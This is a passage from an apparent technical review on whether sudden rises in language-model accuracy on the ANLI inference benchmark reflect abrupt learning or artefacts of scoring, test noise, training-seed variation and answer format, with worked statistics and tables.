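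A bias towards one answer would make accuracy jump even if the model improved steadily. Suppose a model favours "neither" by 1.0 in log-probability on every item, while its evidence for the correct answer, s, grows steadily from zero. On the third of items where "neither" is correct, the margin is s + 1, so the model is right from the start. On the rest, the margin is s − 1, so the model is wrong until s passes 1. Accuracy therefore stays at 33% and then jumps to 100%, while the average margin, s − 1/3, rises steadily throughout. Real items vary, which would make the jump more gradual. Correcting for the bias would make accuracy start rising earlier.

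The choice of continuous score also matters. Suppose a model gives each of "true", "false" and "neither" a probability of 0.01, and later 0.3. It has learned to reply with one of the three words, but it is no better at telling the labels apart. The log-probability of the correct answer rises from −4.6 to −1.2, while the margin stays at zero. A smooth rise in log-probability during the plateau would therefore be weak evidence of hidden progress, and a smooth rise in the margin would be much stronger evidence.

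Lubana and colleagues raise a related objection about arithmetic. If a model has to add 10 and 11, the digit-by-digit measure that Schaeffer and colleagues use gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A measure that rises smoothly is easy to find, but it may not measure progress on the task.

### Chance

Chance could produce a jump through noise in the test or through luck in the training run.

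With 1,200 items, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If a researcher tests 100 checkpoints of such a model and their errors are independent, the best one should score nearly 37%. Picking out that checkpoint afterwards would make noise look like the start of a rise. Noise can also make a slow climb on ANLI, such as from 33% to 35%, hard to see. Schaeffer and colleagues name small test sets as a secondary cause of apparent emergence, because a test with few items can't distinguish a slightly capable model from an incapable one. Noise can't explain a score of 60%, but it could account for much of the apparent sharpness at the start of a rise.

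A jump can also be real but depend on luck in the training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that near a breakthrough, runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two clusters, successes and failures, and that increasing model size mainly raises the chance of success. For example, if runs that learn a skill score 50% on ANLI and the others score 33%, the average score would rise smoothly from about 35% to 48% as the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 90% over a range of model sizes. Someone who trained only one model of each size would see only scores of 33% or 50%, and where the jump appeared would depend on which runs happened to succeed.

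The random seed could also affect when the jump happens within a run. A model might start improving at 250 billion tokens with one seed and at 400 billion with another, or not at all by the end of training. If so, the curve for one model would be little help in predicting when the next will improve.

### A sum of many skills

A child's development can look steady from month to month even though particular skills arrive after long plateaus. A benchmark score may be a similar total. Some ANLI items turn on numbers, others on names, word meanings or facts about the world, and a model may learn to handle each at a different time. In symbols,

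score(t) = Σ wₖ fₖ(t),

where wₖ is the share of items in skill group k, and fₖ(t) is the accuracy on that group after t tokens. Each fₖ might be an S-shaped curve with its own midpoint. The quantization model, a theory of how loss falls with scale, builds on the same idea.

The total can take almost any shape, depending on the midpoints. Widely spread midpoints give a gradual climb, while midpoints that mostly fall close together give one plateau and one rise. Several separate steps require a few large groups that the model learns at widely separated times. The whole climb from 33% to 100% is 67 points, so ten equal groups would add 6.7 points each, which could be visible on a 1,200-item test. A hundred equal groups would add only 0.7 points each, too little to distinguish from noise.

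Some items may need several skills at once. If an item needs four, and the model's chance of applying each one correctly rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of applying all four correctly rises from 6% to 66%. If the model guesses whenever a skill fails, its accuracy on such items rises from about 38% to 77%. Accuracy on these items would therefore rise late and fast even though each skill improved gradually.

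The flexibility is also a weakness, since a theory that fits every curve can't be tested on the total score. To test it, researchers have to specify which items belong together before they look at the curve. Repeating the training run would also help. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes small models that learned algebra puzzles in the same sequence of stages regardless of the seed, with the earliest stages the most abrupt. If ANLI's skill groups are real, models should also learn them in roughly the same order from one run to the next.

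### Learning the answer format

Developmental psychologists have long known that a child can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as not understanding the question. Hu and Frank (2024) make the same argument about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A researcher can test how well a model predicts the last word of a passage by reading off the probability it gives that word, or by asking it in the prompt which word is likely to come next. Asking adds a demand because the model must also understand the question. Hu and Frank found that such extra demands lowered scores most in models with fewer parameters or less training, the same kinds of models whose ANLI scores are flat.

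When a prompt has lettered options, the model must also turn its answer into a letter, a step that *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls symbol binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that the two stages happen at different times. Once a model has read the last option, a simple classifier can predict from its internal activity which option it will pick, but the letter can be predicted only later. If ANLI's plateau is a format problem, a classifier should be able to find the correct label in the model's internal activity while the model's output is still at chance.

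Answer letters can't be the whole obstacle, because GPT-3's prompt had none and its smaller versions still scored at chance. If format explains those scores, the smaller models must have had some other difficulty with it, perhaps not understanding that "Neither" means the passage doesn't settle whether the statement is true. Any such difficulty should affect easy and hard items alike, so if the prompts are similar, scores on SNLI and MNLI should rise at about the same time as scores on ANLI.

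This explanation assumes that an ability exists separately from the way a question draws on it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, give a reason to doubt that. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, asking about each in six formats. In 48% of cases where the model already knew a fact in one format and could generally handle a second, it still could not reliably give the fact in the second. They also found that, in related models, the same fact depended on different parameters in different formats. These were simple facts, such as capitals, and inference may work differently. But a good score with an easier prompt would not prove that the model had the full ability and lacked only the format.

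### What each explanation predicts

*From Approximation to Emergence* regards a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds under different scores, item subsets and prompts, and if a mechanism inside the model supports it. A rerun with another seed is a fifth check. The table applies all five to a plateau and rise on ANLI.

| Explanation | Margin instead of accuracy | Another seed | Inside the network | Kinds of item | Different prompt |
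|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning | Bends at the same point | Onset at a similar point | A new structure forms at or just before the onset | Items that need the structure rise together | Onset hardly moves |
| Effect of the score | Rises steadily through the plateau | Same steady rise | Gradual strengthening | Items with margins nearest zero turn right first | Onset moves if the prompt changes the favoured answer |
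| Noise in the test | No lasting change at the jump | Jump moves or disappears | No matching change | No pattern that repeats on new items | Jump moves or disappears |
| Luck in the run | Jumps in successful runs | Some runs jump early, some late or never | Successful runs have a structure that others lack | Similar items improve in each successful run | Unsuccessful runs stay at chance |
| Many skills | Small rises that add up | Similar order of skill groups | Many changes at different times | Groups rise at different times | Order of groups mostly holds |
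| Answer format | Jumps with the hard format, rises earlier with an easy one | Easy format leads in every run | Correct label is readable before the output shows it | Easy and hard items rise together | Onset comes much earlier with an easy format |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Each skill might arrive abruptly while the total score rises smoothly. A jump can reflect a real change in the model even if its timing depends on the seed. Learning the answer format can itself be abrupt, which would be a phase transition in the ability to answer rather than the ability to infer. Zhao and colleagues combine two of the explanations for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They attribute jumps in MMLU scores to models learning the answer format, and think that near the threshold, whether a given run learns it is partly luck.

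Abrupt learning and the effect of the score can't each explain the whole of the same jump, because the margin can't both bend sharply at the onset and rise steadily through it. The practical difference between them may be smaller than it seems. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post, compares a model to an athlete who jumps steadily higher but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises suddenly. Anyone who can measure the height of the athlete's jumps can predict when the athlete will clear the hurdle. For a task with many parts, researchers may not know what to measure until a model has solved it, so a jump that comes entirely from the scoring could still surprise them.

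No single check in the table can show which explanation is correct. A bend in the margin would fit abrupt learning, chance variation in the training run and the answer format about equally well. Repeating the run could show whether the timing was due to chance, and an easier prompt could show whether the answer format was holding the model back.

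## Does the jump depend on how the answer is asked for and scored?

Explanations based on the prompt or the scoring rule are the easiest to test, because researchers can change either without training a new model. The prompt strongly affects ANLI scores. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* reports results for Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on computer code. When Codex had to answer with a letter, it scored 33.2% on round 1 with no solved examples in the prompt and 61.7% with one.

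The effect of the scoring rule is less certain. The best-known evidence for it comes from arithmetic, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but an ANLI answer is a single label.

### Exact-match scoring in arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two solved examples. They scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy gives credit only when every digit is right. Token edit distance counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

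The table shows why the two scores can look so different, assuming a five-token answer and the same chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one each time. The share of fully correct answers rises by 14 points and then by 42.

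The models followed this pattern. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size, while edit distance improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got a few right, so the apparent zero scores had come partly from having too few questions.

They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. ANLI uses the second. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these two rules. In a more direct test, the jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model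 gives to the options.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the count rose suddenly for some cutoffs. This experiment is closer to ANLI than the arithmetic is, because it applies a cutoff to each item instead of multiplying probabilities.

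*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey, disputes some of these results, partly because of the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The measure divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next, and a result of about 100 counts as emergence. In the survey's example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

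GPT-3's round 3 scores with 50 examples give almost the same result. The best score is 40.2% and the worst is 32.7%, and dividing that 7.5-point gap by the typical change between sizes, 0.9 points, gives 8.3. The measure is therefore not much use for deciding whether ANLI scores jump, because it barely distinguishes a 70-point leap from a 6-point rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that scoring causes every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that jumps on MMLU still appeared with continuous scores.

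### Why a three-way choice is different

ANLI requires only one choice per item, and a model that guesses scores about 33%, whereas a model that can't add scores close to zero on arithmetic. The higher baseline makes it harder to detect weak abilities by adding questions. Researchers can also generate unlimited arithmetic problems, but ANLI has only 6,400 development and test items across its three rounds. Even with all of them, the standard error for a guessing model is about 0.6 points, so a true accuracy of 34% would look like chance.

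The cutoff at a margin of zero remains. Its effect depends on how much the items differ from one another. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If the average margin rises from −0.1 to +0.1, accuracy goes from 46% to 54% when the items' margins are widely spread (σ = 1), and from 16% to 84% when they are close together (σ = 0.1). The same average improvement therefore produces a sharp jump only if many items cross zero together.

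It is also hard to get a plateau from the cutoff alone. The margin compares the correct answer with the higher-scoring of the two wrong ones, so its average is below zero when a model guesses. On the bell curve, an accuracy of 33.3% corresponds to m = −0.43σ, and 60% corresponds to m = 0.25σ. Between those points accuracy rises almost linearly, by 3.6 to 4.0 percentage points for each 0.1σ increase in the average margin, so it would climb steadily if the average margin did and σ stayed the same.

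The 70-billion-parameter model that Madaan and colleagues trained allows a rough check. Suppose its accuracy was 33.3% after 250 billion tokens and 43.5%, the approximate score of fine-tuned BERT, after 500 billion. The average margin would then have risen by about 0.27σ. If the margin had risen at the same rate over the first 250 billion tokens, accuracy would have started at about 24%. But Madaan and colleagues say the model started improving only after 250 billion tokens.

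So a scoring cutoff alone doesn't explain the jump. The margins might also form clumps, for example because the model favours one label on every item, or their spread might change during training. ANLI's selection process could have made the items more alike, since each one had to fool a model, but we can't tell from accuracy alone. Madaan and colleagues also report log-likelihoods, which progressed less steadily than accuracy on ANLI, but these aren't enough to tell either, because they leave out the wrong answers.

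### Probability on the wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, show how much the wrong answers matter. They measured how closely models' scores on individual questions tracked training compute, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice tests, not including ANLI.

The log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the permitted answers added up to 1, it was that high for only about 40%. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further.

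Rescaling causes the problem because it makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On a three-way test like ANLI, a model is always right if it gives the correct answer a rescaled probability above one half, and always wrong if that probability is below a third. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is split between the two wrong answers. At 0.4, for example, the model is right if the wrong answers get 0.3 each, but wrong if they get 0.5 and 0.1.

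Pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can fall smoothly while the probabilities of the wrong answers fluctuate. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased. But among questions with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could differ by many orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out in the average, because accuracy depends on the most probable wrong answer to each question.

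This better explains why accuracy is hard to predict from loss than why it plateaus for a long time. Erratic wrong answers could just as easily make accuracy rise unevenly.

ANLI also differs from the tests in that study because every item has the same three possible answers, whereas the wrong answers to one ARC-Challenge question have little to do with those to the next. A model that becomes more likely to answer "neutral" on ANLI will do so on many items at once. It gains on the third of items where "neutral" is correct and loses on others, so its accuracy may hardly change even though many of its answers do.

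A continuous score doesn't remove the problem. The 2024 study found that the Brier score tracked compute better than accuracy did, but no better than the rescaled probabilities. This is compatible with the earlier LaMDA result, because an average over many questions can rise smoothly even when scores on individual questions are erratic.

A smooth score can also improve without any progress on the task. Suppose a model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.9 on every item and the other two labels 0.05 each. Later it gives each label one third. It can't tell the labels apart at either time, and its accuracy stays near 33%. But its average Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 1.15 to 0.67.

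The average margin has the same weakness, rising from −0.96 to zero in this example. Researchers would need to correct the margins for favoured answers before they could show hidden progress on ANLI. One way is to subtract each label's average log-probability across the whole test. In the example, the corrected margin is zero at both times, as it should be.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Madaan and colleagues varied the number of solved examples given to six finished base models, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. On round 3, all six did rather poorly with no examples and much better with one. Examples beyond the third or fourth added little, and the gains levelled off at around ten.

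Their prompt helps to explain this. It listed the lettered labels without any instruction or question, so it didn't show a base model what the labels were for unless it included a solved example.

The Codex results show the effect separately for letters and for answer text (the cloze format). The few-shot prompts had 27 examples for round 1 and 26 for the other rounds. All scores are percent accuracy.

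| Round | No examples, text | No examples, letters | One example, text | One example, letters | 26–27 examples, text | 26–27 examples, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 33.2 | 35.6 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 54.5 |

When Codex is asked to answer with a letter and given no examples, it scores near chance in all three rounds, like a model on the plateau. Adding one example raises its score by 14 to 28 points. Its parameters are the same in both cases, so a chance-level score in the format without examples is very weak evidence about whether a model can do the inference.

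The text scores slightly overstate the model's ability because the researchers tried three ways of correcting for answer length and common phrases, and kept whichever did best on the test set. Even so, adding one example to the prompt lowered these scores. This may be because a single example shows only one of the three labels, and earlier research had found that language models tend to repeat labels from the prompt. However, the letter format has the same weakness, and its scores went up.

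With 26 or 27 examples in the prompt, the letter and text formats score almost the same on round 3. The choice of format therefore matters most when the prompt has few examples.

There is less reason to attribute GPT-3's low scores to the prompt. GPT-3 was given 50 examples and chose between words rather than letters, but scored no more than 40.2% on any round. Codex scored 14 to 22 points higher with text answers and about half as many examples. The prompts were not identical, but Codex started from GPT-3's parameters, so the extra training on code probably accounts for much of the gap. It is unclear whether that training improved the model's inference or its use of examples.

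The same doubt applies to the training run by Madaan and colleagues. They put four examples in every prompt, which is enough to give a fully trained model most of the benefit of examples. A half-trained model may not yet be able to learn much from them. With GPT-3, 50 examples raised the largest model's round 3 score by almost six points but had no clear effect on the smaller models. The improvement that began at 250 billion tokens could partly reflect when the model learned to use its prompt.

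### Letters and answer text

Asking for an answer letter can also delay the point at which scores start to rise. *OLMES* shows this on MMLU for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Early in training, the model scored at chance with letters but above chance when the evaluator compared the answer texts. The letter score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and later overtook the text score, which levelled off.

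*Answer, Assemble, Ace* isolates the skill of choosing a letter. In one of its tests, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled with letters. Every model in the study named the colour perfectly when it didn't have to answer with a letter. When it did, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went from near chance to nearly 100% accuracy between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

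This resembles the earlier example with σ = 0.1. The questions are almost identical, and when accuracy first became high, the correct letter was only slightly ahead of the others. Its lead kept growing long afterwards. A small shift in such margins can make nearly every answer correct at once, so even this jump may be partly due to the cutoff.

The study also looked at where a model chooses its letter. The researchers ran the model on two versions of a question with the options in different orders, then copied its internal activity at one layer from one run into the other. If the output switched to the other letter, that layer held the choice. In an instruction-tuned OLMo model, layer 24 of 32 mattered most in both the colour test and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. If models use the same mechanism to choose letters across tests, a model without it should fail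 every lettered test, and its scores on several of them should start rising together once it develops.

Madaan and colleagues found that their 70-billion-parameter model started improving after 250 billion tokens on both ANLI and αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. Both tests used letters as answers. We would expect them to start improving together if the answer format explains the jump, though a general improvement in reading could also produce this pattern.

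The 8-billion-parameter model's results are evidence that the letter format doesn't fully explain the jump. The model made fairly steady progress on αNLI, so it had probably learned to answer with A or B, but it never beat chance on SNLI or MNLI, which also used letters. The OLMo model in *OLMES* had learned the letter format after about 1.7 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of what the 8-billion-parameter run used, although the two models were trained on different text.

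The wording of the labels may have been the obstacle. The options in αNLI are ordinary sentences, while those in SNLI, MNLI and ANLI are "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A model could judge a statement correctly without connecting its judgement to these technical terms. Testing the same checkpoints with "true", "can't tell" and "false" would show how much the terms matter.

How a question is asked can greatly change when a model learns to answer it. Elhelo and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B could complete sentences about simple facts from about 70,000 training steps, answer multiple-choice questions about them from 99,000, and handle negated multiple-choice questions from 868,000. It learned to verify statements, the format closest to ANLI's true-or-false judgement, even later, in the last stage of pretraining. ANLI supplies a passage and doesn't ask for remembered facts, so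 the delay may not be as long. But a late rise on ANLI could still come partly from the model learning late to verify statements of any kind.

No format is easier for every test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letters with answer text for 22 models on eight benchmarks, again without ANLI. With no examples, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with text on ARC-Challenge, but 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text on HellaSwag. Ten examples often failed to close such gaps. Lee and colleagues suggest that letters work better when the model has to compare the options, and text works better when the answer naturally continues the prompt. ANLI doesn't fit neatly into either group, and Codex did better with text when it had no examples and with letters when it had some.

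*OLMES* handles this by running both formats and keeping the better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, does the same. This works well for comparing finished models but can make a training curve misleading. The text score might rise early and level off, and the letter score might overtake it much later. The combined curve would then show two rises with a flat stretch between them, even if the model had learned nothing new about the subject at the second rise. Anyone who claims to see two steps on ANLI should check that the format stayed the same throughout.

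### Instruction tuning and written reasoning

LaMDA-PT gained four to eight points on ANLI when Google turned it into FLAN. The gain could come from better inference or from better understanding of the prompt.

Results on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, suggest that the prompt can account for much of such a gain. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its instruction-tuned version, using five examples in the prompt. When the models were scored on the text of each answer, GPT-3's best score was 57.4% and InstructGPT's was 58.4%. When they answered with a letter, GPT-3 scored 41.4% and InstructGPT 77.4%. The text format may have hidden some real improvement, since it doesn't let a model compare the options. Still, InstructGPT gained 36 points with letters and only 1 with text, which suggests that the letter format accounts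 for much of the difference.

GPT-3 had trouble matching answer letters to the options they stood for. On one question, it chose A when A stood for pizza, and still chose A after the researchers reversed the options and A stood for French beans. InstructGPT and Codex were far more consistent when the order changed. The study didn't run GPT-3 or InstructGPT on ANLI, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

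Further training on the task can also reveal ability that doesn't show up with prompting alone. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses such training to forecast jumps on tests other than ANLI.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it answers might help on ANLI, but *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can make the whole answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer could then depend on multiplying the chances of getting each step right, as it did with digits in the arithmetic tasks that showed sudden jumps. Accuracy on ANLI might therefore rise more sharply with explanations than without them, even if each step became reliable only gradually.

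The available ANLI scores don't isolate the effect of how the answer is asked for and scored. In the tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, Grok 4.7 with reasoning scored 2.7 points above Qwen3.8-27B, but these are different models, scored on different numbers of items. A useful comparison would test one model with and without reasoning at several points in its training.

### Which tests used ANLI

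Most of the evidence on scoring comes from other benchmarks. The evidence on prompts includes ANLI, but only for finished models.

| Comparison | On ANLI | On other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and a continuous score, by model size | No | Arithmetic and BIG-Bench |
| Accuracy and a continuous score, during training | One run, with the log-likelihood of the correct letter only | MMLU, C-Eval and four other NLI tests |
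| Probabilities of the wrong answers | No | 12 multiple-choice tests |
| Different numbers of solved examples | GPT-3, Codex and six Llama and Mistral models | Many |
| Letters and answer text, finished models | Codex | 15 models in *OLMES*, 22 in the study by Lee and colleagues |
| Letters and answer text, during training | No | MMLU |
| Before and after instruction tuning | LaMDA-PT and FLAN | OpenBookQA and two others |

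The most useful missing experiment would record the log-probabilities of all three labels at every checkpoint of one training run, with the labels written both as letters and as plain words. This would take little compute for anyone who already has the checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues trained each of their models on 512 GPUs, but testing a model on all five of their benchmarks, with several different numbers of examples, took about 55 minutes on 16 GPUs.

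If the plain-word score rose well before 250 billion tokens, the answer format would largely explain the plateau. If both scores stayed flat while the corrected margins rose steadily, the model would have been making progress that accuracy didn't measure. If the margins stayed flat too, neither the letters nor the cutoff could explain the plateau.

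## Is the jump larger than noise, and does it recur in other training runs?

An ANLI score would change slightly with a different set of 1,200 items or a different training seed. Sampling error, the uncertainty due to the choice of items, is easy to calculate, but researchers have to repeat the training to measure the variation between runs.

### Sampling error

If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has N items, then

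standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

A model that guesses on round 3 has a 1/3 chance of being right on each of the 1,200 items, so the standard error of its accuracy is 1.36 percentage points. Brown and colleagues estimated 1.2 points because they took the round 3 development set to have 1,500 items.

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If two checkpoints answer separate sets of 1,200 items, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.36, or 1.92 points. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 3.8 points, about twice that standard error, less than 5% of the time.

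Brown and colleagues reported 72 ANLI scores. If all of them came from random guessing, the probability that at least one would be as high as GPT-3's 40.2% on round 3 would be less than 1 in 50,000. The model's lead over the 13-billion-parameter version is less certain, at 5.7 points or 2.9 standard errors. GPT-3's 36.8% on round 1 is also weaker evidence. It is 2.3 standard errors above chance, but it is one of nine scores for the model, and the probability that guessing would produce at least one that high is up to 9%.

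Small steps on a training curve are much harder to detect. Madaan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model gained about 10 points between 250 billion and 500 billion tokens, or one point per 25 billion tokens. At that rate, it would need about 95 billion tokens to gain 3.8 points. Comparing two checkpoints closer together than that would usually miss the improvement.

### Comparing answers to the same items

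In practice, researchers score every checkpoint on the same items, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Many items are easy for both checkpoints or hard for both, and only those whose result changes affect the difference in accuracy. If b of the N items go from wrong to right and c go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by (b − c)/N. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, divides b − c by √(b + c) to express the change in standard errors.

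Suppose accuracy rises from 33.3% to 36.0%, a net gain of 32 correct answers. If the two checkpoints' correct answers were unrelated, about 544 items would switch between right and wrong, with 288 gained and 256 lost. The rise would then be 32/√544, or 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be noise. If only 120 items switched, with 76 gained and 44 lost, the same rise would be 2.9 standard errors.

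A paired test may help least on the plateau, where a model can switch from one favoured label to another. A model that went from always answering "neutral" to always answering "entailment" would gain 402 correct answers on the round 3 test set and lose 402 others. A small real improvement would be hard to find among so many changes. The test also requires the answers to individual items, which a published learning curve doesn't include.

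### Choosing the largest step

People usually notice a step on a curve first and test it afterwards. This makes noise look significant, because the largest of many random changes is bound to be fairly large.

The earlier example of 100 checkpoints of a model that only guesses has 99 changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and two or three of them would be rises of more than 3.8 points. The largest rise would typically be nearly 5 points. A researcher would have to require a rise of about 6.3 points to keep the risk of any false step at 5%. Real checkpoints are tested on the same items and resemble their neighbours, so the exact threshold would differ, but the same problem arises.

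Round 3 of ANLI has separate development and test sets of 1,200 items each, so a researcher can search for steps on the development set and then compare the same two checkpoints on the test set. The test-set comparison involves no search, so the 3.8-point threshold applies again, or a lower one if the results are paired by item.

A confirmed rise could still be part of a gradual climb. Suppose accuracy goes from 45% to 51% over 200 billion tokens. A steady climb and a sudden jump halfway through would differ by at most 3 points, and by 1.5 points on average. Telling them apart would take many checkpoints, and preferably more test items or a second run. This is one reason claims of several steps on ANLI need much better data than the claim that the score eventually rises above chance.

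### Variation between training runs

A larger test set reduces only part of the uncertainty. *A Tale of Two Variances*, a study of another kind of neural network, divides it this way:

variance of a score = noise in evaluating a trained model + variance between trained models.

A single run isn't enough to estimate the last term. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) also warns that the total doesn't always shrink steadily as the training set grows, so a single run may be less reliable at some scales than at smaller ones.

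In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the variation between runs directly. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, using the same text in the same order and varying only the starting parameters. They tested 21 checkpoints per model on 13 benchmarks, which did not include ANLI.

The table shows some of their results. The mean is for the final checkpoints, and the variation between seeds is a standard deviation averaged over all 21 stages of training. The sampling errors are the reported 95% margins divided by 1.96. Kendall's tau again measures how steadily the score rises.

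| Test | Items | Chance (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Variation between seeds (points) | Sampling error (points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 50 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 25 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| SIQA | 1,954 | 33 | 46.7 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
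| MMLU, answer text | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

ARC-Challenge is closest to ANLI round 3 in size, and SIQA has three answer options, as ANLI does. Scores on both varied by less than one point across seeds. If ANLI behaves similarly, two runs would typically differ by about a point, far too little to explain a 10-point rise.

The seeds varied most on COPA, the smallest test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a related effect in image classifiers. Repeated runs differed substantially on the test set but would have differed little on the whole population of images it represents. Each run may get a different handful of borderline items right, and these differences mostly cancel out on a large enough test.

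Madaan and colleagues say that the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% margin. But that margin is almost two standard errors, so comparing against it makes the seeds look more consistent than they were. Compared with a sampling error of one standard error, the variation was about half as large on ARC-Challenge and SIQA, but about 1.5 times as large on MMLU with letters. In fine-tuning runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that seeds varied by about twice the usual sampling error, so sampling error is not a safe substitute for repeated runs.

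SIQA also helps to interpret the uneven rise on ANLI. Its tau of 0.66 almost matches the 0.67 for ANLI accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter run, so a tau that low on a three-way test can be explained without assuming that the model learned in several steps.

Continuous scores were less noisy in the ten runs. Madaan and colleagues divided each mean score by its standard deviation across seeds and got a ratio about four times higher for the continuous score on SIQA, and eight times higher on ARC-Challenge. But these means include the score a guessing model would get. If we subtract chance first, assuming it is one divided by the number of options, the ratio is only about 1.3 times higher on SIQA and 1.5 times higher on ARC-Challenge. A continuous score would still help detect a step, but much less than the original ratios suggest.

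The ten runs can't show how much the timing of a jump varies, because the models were still at chance on MMLU with letters when training ended. To see the jump, Madaan and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, but they did not repeat that run. The model's accuracy and continuous score both rose suddenly at around 800 billion tokens.

ANLI scores may vary more while they are rising. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) reports repeated results on round 1 for T0, a 3-billion-parameter model. With 32 examples, T0 averaged about 36%, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With 256 examples, it averaged between 43% and 48%, depending on the type of prompt, with standard deviations from 1.6 to 3.9 points. With 512 examples, two types of prompt averaged about 51%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Differences in prompt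 wording may account for part of this variation, and T0 had already finished pretraining, so the pattern might not hold for a pretraining curve.

### Do other models show the same rise?

Other early models besides GPT-3 also scored above chance on ANLI. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* lists GLaM without examples at 40.9% on round 1 and 38.2% on round 2, which are 5.1 and 3.3 standard errors above chance. LaMDA-PT scored more than four standard errors above chance on all three rounds. GPT-3 also improved on RTE, a two-label inference test, where its score with solved examples rose from 60.6% at 13 billion parameters to 72.9% at 175 billion.

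These results make it very unlikely that the rise above chance on ANLI is a fluke, though scores from finished models can't show whether the rise was sudden.

On MMLU, the rise has appeared in training runs by different developers, but at different token counts and amounts of compute. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model described earlier began to improve at answering with letters after about 400 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10²² operations. The 13-billion-parameter model jumped at about 6.2 × 10²² operations, nearly four times as many. The two models were trained on different text, which may explain the gap.

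### A threshold in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss may be a better guide, because it measures how well a model of any size has learned its training text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They trained each model on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens.

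Scores from all three model sizes fell on roughly the same curve for each test when plotted against loss, but mostly formed a separate curve for each size when plotted against compute.

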